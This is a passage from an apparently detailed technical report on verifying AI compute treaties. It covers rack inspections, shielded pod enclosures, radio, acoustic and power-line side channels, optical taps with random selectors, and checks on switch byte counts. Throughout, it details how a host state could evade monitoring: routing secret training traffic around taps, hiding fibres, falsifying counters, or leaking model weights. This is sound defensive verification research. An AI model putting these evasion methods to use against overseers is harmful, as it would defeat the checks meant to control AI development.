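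| Unannounced opening of racks | Hidden hardware in the sampled racks | Rare hardware in the other racks | A part that is absent from the design |
| Cameras and guarded gates | New cables, swapped equipment | Anything in place before the cameras | A visit with no matching repair |

### How many racks to open

The sampling formula for traffic records, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies to racks, with p as the fraction that have a flaw and n as the number that inspectors open. If 10% of racks have the flaw, inspectors who open 10 racks have a 65% chance of finding it. If only 1% have it, the chance falls to just under 10%, and inspectors would have to open about 300 racks to reach 95%. These figures assume that inspectors notice the flaw in every affected rack they open, and if they notice it only half the time, they need to open about 600 to reach 95%.

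A hidden cable can connect just two racks, so a host might not need to alter even 1% of its racks. With 72 GPUs to a rack, a 200,000-GPU data center has about 2,800 racks, and inspectors would have to open 78% of them for a 95% chance of reaching at least one end of that cable. Opening racks at random can deter a scheme with many hidden links but is nearly useless against a single one.

Repeated visits improve the odds of detection if the host leaves the hardware in place. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers a suggestive precedent for data centers. AI inspectors with the same quota who opened 10 racks per visit would have an 84% chance of finding a flaw present in 1% of the country's racks within a year. The chance would be about 60% after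 six months, by which time a secret training run might be over.

Inspectors can see a cable leaving a rack without opening the rack. MIRI thinks they could check most of a data center's pods from the outside, by eye or with measuring instruments. It would make sense to trace external cables in nearly every pod and to open racks only to look for hardware that isn't visible from outside.

The host loses working time when a rack is opened. In an example from Cankaya, a pod of 256 older GPUs earns about $100,000 a day from inference. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would earn about $28,000 a day, so stopping 300 such racks for a day each would cost around $8 million. Newer racks earn more, and the loss can extend beyond the stopped rack, because even a brief break in one link can disrupt a training job that depends on communication among all its GPUs. The verifier could let the host save a checkpoint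 before shutting down a rack, if inspectors keep the rack in view throughout.

Disassembly can reveal an undeclared drive or radio, but probably not a transmitter built into a component at the factory. X-rays can help find one. Electronics companies already detect counterfeits by comparing X-rays of suspect components with those of known-good examples, and MIRI points out that a security standard for AI facilities requires the same kind of examination. A trustworthy example may be hard to get if the host's own industry made the part.

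Destructive teardown is the most thorough inspection method. If inspectors can take the hardware away, they have practically unlimited time to study it, and the host can't know what they will find. But MIRI prices a rack at $4 million, so destroying 300 racks would cost $1.2 billion. A more realistic programme would destroy cheap components that are also good hiding places, such as cables and power supplies. MIRI is unsure whether teardown favours the inspector or a state that has tampered with its supply chain.

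Nobody has yet routinely run inspections this thorough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats ordinary site inspections as deployable today, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a four-level scale for auditing AI. Only the highest level combines short-notice visits with destructive testing, and the scale's creators do not consider that level feasible yet.

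### Design verification at nuclear sites

The closest precedent in arms control is design information verification. The operator of a nuclear facility gives the IAEA a description of its design, and inspectors check that the facility matches the description and contains no undeclared activities. Hiroshima for Peace reports 676 such verifications between July 2021 and June 2022, alongside 2,262 inspections.

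*Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification* (Jung, Lebrun and colleagues) describes how the IAEA verifies a facility's design. Inspectors mostly used blueprints, visual checks and simple hand-held instruments. Newer tools include a laser scanner that can build a three-dimensional model of a room in a few minutes, accurate to the millimetre. Inspectors first compare this reference model with the operator's drawings. On a later visit they scan the room again, not necessarily from the same spot, and software marks every object that has moved by more than a chosen distance.

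They also use ground-penetrating radar, which can reveal a metal box under a floor. It reaches up to 15 metres into dry sand, granite or concrete, but sometimes less than one metre into wet clay.

In a data center, laser scans could show a new duct, a shifted wall or an extra pipe, and radar could help find a trench under the floor. But a fibre is less than a millimetre thick, so a scan would probably miss one more strand in a crowded cable tray. Data centers also change much more often than the structure of a nuclear plant, so the software would flag many legitimate changes every day. And a hidden path that predates the first scan becomes part of the reference model, unless inspectors spot it when they compare the model with the drawings.

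The analogy also fails because the inspectors are looking for different things. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the IAEA combines its inspections with accounts of declared nuclear material and with environmental samples. If uranium goes missing, the accounts may not balance, and handling it can leave traces. A host that copies a model's weights still has the original, and copying leaves no physical residue to sample. Inspectors would therefore have to rely more on design checks in a data center than they do in a nuclear plant.

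Even with these advantages, the IAEA finds it much harder to rule out undeclared activity than to confirm what a state has declared. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, from NEI Magazine, covers 137 states that had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. In another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material. *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* adds that inspectors struggle with the volume of data, the complexity of the plants and operators' concerns about proprietary information. An AI data center would present the same difficulties.

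### A boundary that only monitored fibres cross

A verifier who can't find every hidden cable can still try to block those that leave a pod of GPU racks. MIRI proposes putting each pod in a sheet-metal enclosure inside a guarded building. Its example pod has 576 GPUs in eight racks of 72. Data may cross the boundary only over monitored fibres. Power, air and coolant must also cross it, so the verifier controls each of these openings. Inspectors can then focus on a limited number of crossings instead of tracing every cable inside.

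A fibre is so thin that a host could hide one inside almost any solid object that crosses the boundary, so the enclosure has to interrupt those objects too. MIRI suggests letting the cooling water fall through open air into a transparent tank, where inspectors could see a fibre in the stream. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel. An inspector can test the metal walls by switching on a radio transmitter inside and measuring how much of its signal gets out.

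Declared fibres can also carry data that the monitor does not read. For example, a host could add a second colour of light that the verifier's receiver does not register. Optical-electrical-optical conversion addresses this. The verifier's device converts the host's light into an electrical signal, then uses its own laser to send the same bits onward, so no light made by the host leaves the enclosure. The host could still hide messages in the bits themselves and in whatever part of their timing survives the conversion.

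The cost depends on what the pod does. A pod that serves a model by itself needs little outside bandwidth, and a handful of 200 or 400 Gbit/s transceivers could handle all of it. Large-scale training needs hundreds of fast transceivers per pod, and MIRI estimates that these cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the monitored servers. Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. Cankaya reports that manufacturers of these transceivers already struggle to meet demand.

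Where conversion is too expensive, MIRI suggests using passive splitters and a sensor that moves at random among many fibres to detect unusual light. The verifier would keep the sensor's exact abilities secret, so a host could not know which signals were safe to send. This method relies on deterrence, so it would do little against a host willing to take the risk.

The door is probably the enclosure's weakest point. At the failure rate Cankaya and colleagues use, a pod of 576 GPUs has an unexpected hardware failure about every three and a half days. If each repair needs a technician, guards will have to supervise a person entering each pod with tools and spare parts about twice a week. The enclosure also does not block or monitor communication among the racks inside it. Smaller enclosures would leave less of this traffic unwatched, but the verifier would have to build and guard more of them.

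### Radio, sound, power lines and cooling water

Data can also cross a boundary without a network cable. Researchers have made ordinary computers leak information by radio, sound and changes in power use, and purpose-built transmitters are much faster. The table lists data rates that MIRI collected from published experiments, and how long it would take at each rate to copy a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

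| Path | Rate | Conditions | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound through steel | 17 Mbit/s | About 6 cm of steel, devices attached to clean, flat surfaces | 9 hours |
| Sound through steel and water | 4 Mbit/s | Across the layers, not along a pipe | 1.6 days |
| Ultrasound in air | 800 kbit/s | 0.7 m, purpose-built devices | 8 days |
| Ultrasound in air | 180 kbit/s | 6 m, purpose-built devices | 36 days |
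| Radio from ordinary memory chips | 300 kbit/s | Point-blank range | 22 days |
| Radio from ordinary memory chips | 100 kbit/s | Through 15 cm of concrete | 65 days |
| Power line | 1 kbit/s | Software only, no added hardware | 18 years |
| Magnetic field | 40 bit/s | 1.5 m, through a metal cage | Over 400 years |

Most of these experiments took place under favourable conditions, and none tested an AI data center, where fan noise would make ultrasound harder to detect. But a state could build better equipment than a university group. The power-line result also understates the danger, because household devices that send data over mains wiring already reach several megabits per second. Even 100 kbit/s could carry over 6,000 tokens per second from secret inference.

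The verifier can limit all these paths using the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the available frequency band in hertz, and S and N are the power of the signal and of the noise at the receiver. If signal and noise are equally strong, a band 10 kHz wide carries at most 10 kbit/s. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 67 kbit/s. Very slow channels such as heat and magnetism have a small B and need little attention. For other channels, the verifier can narrow the band with filters, weaken the signal with shielding, or raise the noise by broadcasting random signals (jamming).

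MIRI calculates that limiting a radio band 1 GHz wide to 1 kbit/s requires noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. If a shield lets through one part in 100,000 of the signal, the jamming needs to be only about 14 times as strong as the original transmission. Some existing high-security enclosures let through one part in 10 billion over a wide range of radio frequencies. An AI pod's enclosure would perform worse, because air, power and fibres need openings. MIRI's design therefore routes them through channels with at least two right-angle bends and uses jamming to mask any signal that still leaks out.

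The verifier can still monitor radio signals while jamming them. Because it generates the noise, it can subtract that noise from what its sensors receive. It can also pause the jammer at times the host cannot predict. MIRI cites ordinary radios that reduced interference from their own transmissions about 8,000-fold.

The effects of the two defences multiply only if the jamming reaches the host's receiver at full strength. It does so when the receiver is in a neighbouring rack, behind a metal sheet but facing the jammer. If the receiver is in the corridor outside, the enclosure weakens the jamming along with the signal, so the verifier would need to jam or listen there too. The calculation also needs an upper limit on the host's transmitter power, which the verifier can get only from sensors and inspections. If inspectors overlook a strong transmitter, the real limit is higher than the calculated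 one.

Power cables are the hardest path to secure because a filter has to let the mains current through. Commercial high-security filters typically also pass signals in the kilohertz range. MIRI estimates that this leaves 10–67 kbit/s per cable, or 640 kbit/s to 4.3 Mbit/s across the 64 cables in its example pod. Jamming could reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable, but 64 cables at 50 bit/s each would still carry 3.2 kbit/s, most of a 5 kbit/s allowance for the whole pod.

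Leaks from separate pods add up in the same way. A data center with 200,000 GPUs would have about 350 pods of this size. If each leaked 5 kbit/s and the host could collect the leaks and send them out of the building, the total would be about 1.7 Mbit/s, or more than 100,000 tokens per second. A limit for each pod is therefore not enough, and the outer wall needs a much stricter limit per chip.

Sound is easier to block. A single metal panel stops about 99.99% of the energy in airborne ultrasound. Spacing the racks apart and putting them on vibration-damping mounts keeps sound from travelling through solid material. The falling water that exposes a hidden fibre also stops sound travelling through the coolant.

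### Whether a kilobit limit is realistic

In its three-week survey of May 2026, MIRI estimates that the materials needed to reach a limit of a few kilobits per second cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a pod of eight racks, or about 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price. Most of the uncertainty comes from the power filters, which manufacturers now build largely by hand and to order. The lower figure assumes mass production.

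Nobody has built the system, and MIRI expects states to want a prototype, and to have friendly experts attack it, before they trust the design. The physics behind each measure is well established, but that does not show that an enclosure with doors, cooling and hundreds of fibres can meet the limit after years of repairs. Even if the actual price were several times the estimate, it would be small next to the cost of the racks, so testing the enclosure's performance is more important than checking its price.

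In an April note, Cankaya of MIRI judged the risk from physical side channels negligible, provided the data center had rudimentary defences such as radio jamming and acoustic noise. Cankaya took the fastest known leaks to be typically about 1 kbit/s at 3 metres and 100 bit/s at 7 metres. The May survey includes a 2020 result in which ordinary memory chips leaked data by radio 300 times faster than the 3-metre figure, though only at very close range. The April note also deals mainly with unintended emissions from standard equipment, while the May survey considers a state that hides transmitters where a trained inspector would not find them.

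The May assumption fits a treaty between rivals better, so a verifier should not treat these channels as negligible. According to both documents, though, cheap defences should work. In June, Cankaya and colleagues listed radio emissions, power-line signals and heat among the channels their gateway cannot control, and left them for others to solve.

If a treaty had to start in a hurry, MIRI would first address radio emissions from standard components and signals in power lines, then add other defences as filter production grew. Radio looks more urgent. The power-line attack in the survey reached only 1 kbit/s without hidden hardware, whereas memory chips already in the racks could send a hundred times as much through a concrete wall.

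## Checking that traffic cannot be routed around the taps

Even if inspectors have traced every cable, the host can send secret traffic over a declared link that has no tap. Inspecting the wiring won't reveal this, because the link is legitimate. When only some of the links between two machines have taps, the host chooses which traffic the taps record, and in modern AI networks it can make that choice for each packet.

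### How AI networks choose a path

Most AI clusters use a layout called a fat tree, which *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) describes as the de facto standard. In its simplest form, servers plug into leaf switches, and every leaf switch connects to every spine switch, so a message between servers on different leaves can pass through any spine.

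In a conventional network, switches build routing tables that list the usable exits for each destination. A switch then applies a formula to each packet's header to choose one exit, so all packets of a transfer usually follow the same route. This works poorly for AI because several huge transfers can end up on one link while other links are nearly idle.

Adaptive routing avoids this by choosing a route for each packet. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz et al., 2026) describes switches that compare the queues at their output ports and send each packet through one of the least congested. The server's network card also spreads packets over several separate networks, called planes. Clusters totaling more than a million GPUs use this system.

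*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how the sender's network card chooses each packet's route in OpenAI and Microsoft's largest training clusters. For each connection, the card prepares a set of typically 128 to 256 routes and rotates through them, a technique known as packet spraying. The address on each packet names the switches along its route, and the switches follow it. Their routing tables almost never change, so a verifier who audited the tables would learn nothing about which links the traffic used. The card also supports a list of links to avoid. Operators use this list for broken links, but a host could add tapped links to it.

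Other suppliers offer similar flexibility. *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026) describes a Broadcom network card that selects a path for each packet across up to eight planes. Google Cloud says its Virgo network also has several independent planes.

Google's TPU pods use optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fibre to another with tiny movable mirrors. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that these switches connect racks of 64 chips and can change the connections in milliseconds. Software can combine racks from anywhere in the pod for a job. An inspector could therefore trace every fibre to its optical switch and still not know which racks exchange data.

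The host runs all this equipment, and frequent faults give it an innocent explanation for changing routes. During a training job on 75,000 GPUs, Araujo and colleagues had to reboot spine switches four times. Links between leaf and spine switches fail often, and operators mostly ignore these failures because the software bypasses a failed path within tens of microseconds. A tapped link that suddenly stops carrying traffic is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

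A treaty could require fixed routes, but honest operators would lose performance. In NVIDIA's own tests, a model took 735 milliseconds per training step with conventional routing and 667 with adaptive routing. The verifier would also need a way to confirm that the host kept to those fixed routes, and the host could falsify its routing logs.

### Traffic that turns back below the taps

A small network with two spines and four leaves, each leaf connected to four servers, has 16 links between servers and leaves and 8 between leaves and spines. The table shows which messages the taps would record in this network.

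| Tapped links | Two servers on the same leaf | Different leaves, through spine 1 | Different leaves, through spine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 links to spine 1 | Missed | Recorded | Missed |
| All 8 leaf-to-spine links | Missed | Recorded | Recorded |
| All 16 server-to-leaf links | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |

Taps on the links to spine 1 record about half the traffic between leaves if the software spreads packets evenly, but none if the host excludes spine 1.

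Taps on all eight leaf-to-spine links solve that problem, but they still miss messages between servers on the same leaf, which don't cross those links. Each server has 15 possible partners, three of them on its own leaf, so the taps would miss 20% of the traffic if every server communicated equally with all the others. A host that ran its secret job on the four servers of one leaf could hide all of the job's traffic.

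In real clusters, far more machines can share a leaf switch. In the eight-plane design that Araujo and colleagues describe, each leaf serves 256 network cards, compared with 32 in a conventional three-tier design. With one card per GPU, 256 GPUs can exchange data without sending it through a spine switch, twice as many as in the pods of Scher and Thiergart's worked example. Keeping traffic on one leaf would not slow it down either, since two cards on the same leaf exchanged about 770 Gbit/s in tests, the same as two cards on different leaves.

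The unmonitored group can be even larger if the operator wires the network by "rail", which Khashab and colleagues say is typical for their networks. One leaf then serves the first GPU of many servers, another serves the second, and so on. A message can change rails over the fast links inside a server before it reaches a leaf. With 256 servers of eight GPUs each, 2,048 GPUs could communicate this way without sending anything through a spine.

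Tapping the server-to-leaf links would expose this traffic. Doing so wouldn't necessarily require more taps, because a leaf in these designs has as many links to servers as to spines. The cabling makes it difficult, because at this level it is often copper or a type of short-range fibre that leaves too little light for a splitter. Cankaya expects the leaf-to-spine links to be the lowest level that is practical to tap in most data centers. Even taps on every server link would miss traffic inside a scale-up domain.

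### Several taps on a path, or separate networks

One remedy is to place taps at several points along each path and compare their records. If a tap records a packet going from a leaf switch to a spine switch, a tap on the far side of the spine should record the same packet leaving. A packet that only one of the two taps records may have taken an undeclared route.

The comparison must allow for normal network behaviour. In the OpenAI and Microsoft system, each switch removes its own entry from the address before forwarding the packet, so the verifier must compare contents instead of complete packets. A congested switch can also drop a packet's contents and forward only the header, to prompt the sender to retransmit. The verifier would then see a mismatch even though nobody had cheated. Cankaya notes that every path that matters still needs at least one tap.

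Another remedy is to give each kind of traffic its own physical network. This reduces the number of paths to check, and an inspector can rely on where a cable runs instead of on a packet's label. Commercial practice already partly does this. Google Cloud describes three separate networks: one inside each pod, one for traffic among accelerators in different pods, and one for both storage and outside access.

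But the servers connect to more than one of these networks and can pass data between them. A host could send training updates over the storage network to avoid taps on the scale-out fabric. Cankaya's example pod has 128 storage ports of 200 Gbit/s each, or 25.6 Tbit/s in total. That is a quarter of what the pod can send to other pods over its scale-out fabric, and low-communication training can run over a single 400 Gbit/s link. Separating the networks therefore helps only if the verifier monitors all of them.

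Each plane in recent AI networks carries the same kinds of traffic and reaches every network card, so the planes do not provide this kind of separation. If the verifier tapped seven of eight planes, the eighth would still connect each GPU to every other GPU at 100 Gbit/s.

### A splitter on every link

The verifier could also put a passive splitter on every link at the chosen level and record only one link at a time. In Cankaya's design for traffic between pods, the monitoring fibres all lead to an optical selector, which connects one of them at random to the recording equipment. Traffic on any route the host chooses at that level passes through a splitter that the verifier might be recording from.

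Suppose there are 256 fibres and the selector picks a new one every second. The host sends secret traffic on one fibre, 1% of the time. In any given second, the chance that the verifier is watching the right fibre while it carries secret traffic is

1/256 × 1/100 = 1/25,600

Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the expected number of hits is about 100. The first would come after about seven hours on average, and there is a 95% chance of at least one within 21 hours.

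If that one fibre has no splitter, the verifier will never get a hit, however often it samples the other 255. With a splitter there, it could record a tenth as often and still get about 10 hits a month. So covering every link is much more important than recording a large share of the traffic.

The host also cannot escape detection by spreading its secret data over all 256 fibres. Each capture would contain less of that data, but many more captures would contain some.

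Low-communication training gives the verifier fewer chances to catch an exchange. In the hypothetical run of a 671-billion-parameter model, updates are compressed to about 18 GB and exchanged every 5,000 seconds over a single 400 Gbit/s fibre. Each exchange would last about 0.37 seconds, and there would be some 518 in 30 days. The expected number of hits falls to just under three, which leaves a 6% chance of missing every exchange. A second selector working independently would reduce that chance to about 0.4%.

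### What the proposed design would record

Cankaya's example has eight spine switches with 64 ports each, or 512 ports in total, but only 256 fibres to tap. The figures agree if half the ports connect to the pod's own leaf switches and half to other pods. The 256 links to other pods each carry 400 Gbit/s in each direction, which gives the stated total of 204.8 Tbit/s.

Cankaya proposes recording 0.01% of this traffic, about 20 Gbit/s. The selector would deliver one link out of 256, which is 0.39% of the total, or up to 800 Gbit/s counting both directions, so the recorder would keep only about a fortieth of that link's traffic. Even this would fill about 220 TB of storage a day if the network ran at full capacity.

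The calculation of 100 hits assumes that the recorder catches any secret traffic during the second it is watching. If it instead records one continuous fortieth of each second, it can miss short bursts. In the low-communication example, the chance of at least one hit in 30 days drops from 94% to about 55%. Spreading many brief recordings across the second would recover most of the loss without using more storage.

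The figure of 256 fibres is also a simplification. The transceivers in Cankaya's example divide a 400 Gbit/s link among four fibres in each direction, so 256 links contain 2,048 fibres, and a selector with 256 inputs could monitor only an eighth of them. Cankaya lists this division among the unresolved problems. A host could put its secret traffic on fibres that never reach the selector, so the verifier would need more inputs or a way to combine the fibres.

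Light loss is another problem. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light weakens the working link slightly, which Cankaya expects to cause measurably more failures across a large data center. Depending on the transmitter, the monitoring branch would get anywhere from slightly too little light for a good receiver to modestly more than it needs. This estimate leaves out the light lost in the selector, which could use up much of the surplus. Amplifiers could help, but nobody has built and tested the complete arrangement.

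TPU pods are harder to cover. Google's Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips in 144 racks. If each rack has 96 optical links, as in the earlier generation that Jouppi and colleagues describe, the pod has 13,824 connections to the optical switches. A splitter on each connection would catch traffic however the switches' mirrors moved. But these fibres carry light in both directions at the same wavelength, and the switches already use up much of the available signal, so Cankaya considers these fibres particularly unsuitable for passive taps. Monitoring between pods would still catch the largest jobs, such as the training of Gemini 2.5, which Google ran across several pods of 8,960 chips in more than one data center.

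Before relying on a selector, the verifier should test its coverage. The host could send a known pattern over each declared link in turn while the verifier checks that it appears on the right branch. After that, a dark branch on a supposedly active link would need an explanation. An unusually quiet branch could also be a clue that traffic is bypassing the tap. Khashab and colleagues find that adaptive routing normally loads parallel links almost equally and that an imbalance usually indicates a fault. In their networks, up to 3% of traffic cannot use adaptive routing, so small differences are normal.

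### Keeping the selection secret

Random selection works only if the host can't tell which fibre the verifier is watching or will watch next. If the selector moved through the 256 fibres in a fixed order, the host could pause its secret traffic for one second in every 256. It would lose 0.4% of its transmission time, and the expected number of hits would fall from 100 to zero.

Learning the choice just after the selector moved would be almost as useful to the host as learning it beforehand. The network can redirect traffic within tens of microseconds, so a host that learned the choice after one millisecond could hide its traffic for the remaining 999 milliseconds of a one-second interval.

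The host cannot tell from the splitter whether anyone is recording, because the splitter diverts the same share of light either way. Reflections from the selector might reveal this by travelling back up the fibre, but an optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, can block them. The selector's control signals, sound or power use might also reveal its position, so the host should have no access to the selector during operation.

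A less obvious risk is that the reports sent to the verifier could reveal which fibre is being tapped. In the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, the host can observe everything the verifier receives, to make sure that no secrets leave the building. If a tap sent its hashes immediately, the host could match them to its own traffic and identify the fibre. The tap should therefore hold each report until the selector has moved to another fibre. Delivering hashes in batches at fixed intervals, which Cankaya proposed to stop the verifier from hiding messages in their timing, would also help conceal the fibre.

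The host may worry that the verifier will aim the selector at the links it most wants to spy on. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol, which produces random numbers that neither side controls, for a different task in the gateway. For link selection, the host must not learn the result until recording ends. The verifier could choose a secret number and send the host a hash commitment to it, and the host could reply with its own number. The verifier would combine the two numbers to determine, say, the next hour's selections. At the end of the hour, it would reveal its secret number so the host could check that the selector had followed the agreed sequence.

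### Recognising undeclared traffic

Capturing secret data helps only if the verifier can tell it from declared traffic. On the scale-out fabric, both are streams of raw numbers. Cankaya proposes that the host label each transfer with its job, data type, layer and training step, so that the verifier needs to replay only that part of the declared computation. If the host gives secret data a false label, the replay should produce numbers that differ from the captured ones.

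AI computations are difficult to replay exactly, and even a small difference changes the hash completely. Cankaya therefore suggests storing the sampled data itself, so that the verifier can accept a close match.

Packet spraying makes identification harder, because a single fibre carries only scattered pieces of each transfer. In the OpenAI and Microsoft system, though, every data packet includes the memory address where the receiver should put its contents, which the verifier could use to work out where each piece belongs. The host writes the addresses, but each piece still has to match the replay at the position its address gives.

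Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to confirm from sampled traffic that a cluster ran only its declared code. They also point out that accelerators may encrypt the data they exchange. The verifier would then need the keys, or the host would have to turn encryption off.

The 100 hits in the example could therefore lead to far fewer detections. If the verifier recognises secret data in only 1% of the captures that contain it, the expected number of detections in 30 days is about one, and the chance of at least one is 64%. The result is the same if recognition is perfect but the verifier can replay only one capture in a hundred.

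Innocent faults can also cause false alarms. The selector makes about 2.6 million captures in 30 days. If the verifier replayed them all and innocent faults caused mismatches in one of every 100,000, an honest host would trigger about 26 alarms a month.

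## Testing whether switches, network cards and taps report truthfully

Optical taps won't cover every link any time soon. They don't work on copper, and Cankaya estimates that monitoring just one level of the scale-out fabric worldwide would take about 390,000 optical selectors, whereas manufacturers produced some 10,000 in 2023. Switches and network cards already count their own traffic, and many switches can copy packets to a monitoring port. These records are almost free and cover copper as well as fibre. But they come from devices the host owns, so the verifier needs a way to test them.

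### Where a byte count comes from

A chip in each switch or network card counts traffic by adding the length of every passing packet to a small register for that port. The device's firmware reads the register, the operating system passes the value on, and a monitoring program fetches it at intervals and sends it to a database that the verifier can see. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, the registers updated almost at once during a burst of traffic, but the program exported a reading only every 15 seconds.

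Someone who controls any one of these layers can falsify the result. A chip can leave some packets out of the count, and firmware can report any number in place of the one in the register. An altered operating system can hide a network card from the monitoring program. Someone who controls the program or the database can edit the figures afterwards. Checking the upper layers does not detect tampering in the lower ones. If the firmware supplies a false number, the monitoring program will export it, even if the verifier wrote that program and nobody has altered it.

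Suppose the verifier uses the prototype's alarm threshold of 2 GB an hour, and the host secretly exchanges a 16 GB set of updates. The host could omit the port that carried them, or scale every reading down to a tenth, which leaves 1.6 GB. It could delay the readings and spread the 16 GB over nine hours, at about 1.8 GB an hour. It could also replace the readings with ones from a quiet afternoon. Delay is the easiest to catch because it doesn't change the total, so a verifier who adds up several weeks of readings may see too much traffic for the declared work. In the other cases the total is false, and only a comparison with another measurement can reveal it.

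Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software-only version "trivially spoofable" and think an average developer could mask violations without much effort. A host might not need to falsify anything, because the program reads only the main Ethernet card and the internal PCIe connection on each server and would miss traffic over a second card or the management network. They relaxed the security requirements because they intended the system as a confidence-building measure within a single country, where the weakness may be tolerable.

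Port mirroring also starts in the switch chip, which duplicates packets as they pass. The switch's software decides which ports, directions and kinds of packet the chip copies. Packet contents are harder to fake than traffic totals because the verifier can compare them with a replay of the declared computation, but that comparison won't reveal secret packets that the software left out. The host can also plausibly blame missing packets on the monitoring port's limited capacity. A 400 Gbit/s link can carry 800 Gbit/s counting both directions, so a monitoring port of the same speed has to drop up to half the copies when the link is busy. A verifier who accepts mirrored traffic therefore still needs an independent count of how much traffic there should be.

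### Comparing a device with its neighbour

The main cross-check comes from research on hijacked internet routers. *Detecting disruptive routers* (Bradley, Cheung and colleagues, 1998) presented WATCHERS, a protocol that detects routers that drop or misroute packets. It relies on conservation of flow: data that enters a device must either be destined for that device or leave again. The bytes that one device counts as sent over a cable should also match the bytes that the device at the other end counts as received.

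In this example, one group of servers is connected to switch A and a second group to switch B, with one cable between the switches. In an hour, the first group sends the second 1 GB of declared traffic and 100 GB of secret updates. The host wants the records to show only the 1 GB. The table shows the six counts along the route, in GB, as the host alters more and more of them.

| Counters the host alters | First group's cards, sent | Switch A, received | Switch A, sent | Switch B, received | Switch B, sent | Second group's cards, received | Where the counts disagree |
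|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 | Nowhere, but the total is far too high |
| A's port to B | 101 | 101 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 | Inside A, and on the cable |
| Both ends of the cable | 101 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 101 | 101 | Inside A and inside B |
| Every port on both switches | 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 | Between the switches and the cards |
| Every port and every card | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nowhere |

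A careless host gets caught in the three middle rows. In the last row, the host has subtracted 100 GB from the count at every point on the route. The servers produced the data themselves, so there is no earlier count to compare with these.

The same trick works in a network of any size. Let f be the true traffic on each link and h the secret part of it. At every switch, as much of f comes in as goes out, and likewise for h, so the traffic that the host reports, f − h, balances too. More comparisons between the host's own devices won't help, because f − h passes all of them.

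An independent tap on the cable between A and B would expose the false reports, because it would record 101 GB where the switches report 1 GB, a difference of h. In a larger network, one tap checks only the traffic that crosses its link. The verifier doesn't have to measure every link, only enough of them that all traffic between the two groups must cross a measured one. In the earlier network of two spine switches and four leaves, taps on one leaf's two upward links are enough to check everything that leaf's servers exchange with the rest of the network. Traffic between servers on that leaf remains unverified.

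The verifier would not need to watch every link continuously. It could install a splitter on every link and a selector that switches between links at random each second, and the host would commit to its byte counts before learning which links had been watched. As with racks, about 300 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding a false count if 1% were false. The tap would only have to count bytes, so the verifier could run far more checks than if it had to replay computations. However, the verifier could not tell from a true count what the bytes were for, and the readings would have to come much more often than every 15 seconds.

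### Hijacked routers and a dishonest owner

WATCHERS had problems even in its intended use. *Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols* (Hughes, Aura and Bishop, 2000) showed that it relied on assumptions it did not sufficiently verify, and that an attacker could defeat it. *Detecting and Isolating Malicious Routers* (Mızrak, Cheng and colleagues, 2006) called conservation of flow "fragile". Used alone, the method detects only lost packets, and a malicious router can make up new packets to restore the count.

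Their system, Fatih, also offers stronger comparisons. In one, each router computes a fingerprint of every packet's contents, and routers along the path compare their sets of fingerprints. This reveals altered, invented and misdirected packets as well as missing ones. A stricter version keeps the fingerprints in order, to catch a router that shuffles packets. The fingerprints have to allow for the few header fields that routers legitimately change in transit. Storing a fingerprint for every packet also takes a lot of space, and Mızrak and colleagues discuss ways to compress the sets.

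Fatih was designed for users who want their packets to arrive, so it doesn't have to find a router that forwards traffic correctly but misreports it. Treaty monitoring does have to find such a router, because the false reports are the violation and the host's network probably works perfectly.

Mızrak and colleagues also give an example of collusion, in which an attacker controls the third, fourth and fifth of seven routers in a row. The fourth drops 80 of every 100 packets, and the other two help hide the loss. The first five routers report 100 packets and the last two report 20, so the discrepancy appears between the fifth and sixth routers, where the attacker's control ends. Fatih therefore relies on the assumption that an attacker controls only a limited number of neighbouring routers. A host state controls every router in its data center, so nothing there can serve as the sixth router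 unless the verifier supplies a tap.

If one router reports sending 20 packets and the next reports receiving 10, Fatih can't determine whether 10 packets disappeared or the first router misreported. When both routers have the same owner, a treaty verifier can leave that question open at first, because the host is responsible for both and has to explain the difference.

Counts also differ slightly when nobody has tampered with them, because networks lose packets when they are congested and two devices never read their registers at exactly the same moment. On a full 400 Gbit/s link, a difference of one millisecond is 50 MB. If the verifier tolerated a mismatch of 0.1%, the host could hide 50 MB/s on that link, which is 50 times the 1 MB/s threshold for training. Comparing totals over a whole day makes the timing error matter much less, because it stays at 50 MB while secret traffic of 1 MB/s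 adds up to 86 GB. Packet losses grow with traffic, however, so these comparisons are much more useful on a quiet or capped link than on a busy one.

### Altered firmware in practice

Outsiders have changed the software on network devices they did not own. Mızrak and colleagues cited one network operator's record of more than 5,000 hijacked routers and an underground market in access to them. Most of those attackers would not have needed to change any code, because ordinary commands on commercial routers were enough to divert or drop traffic.

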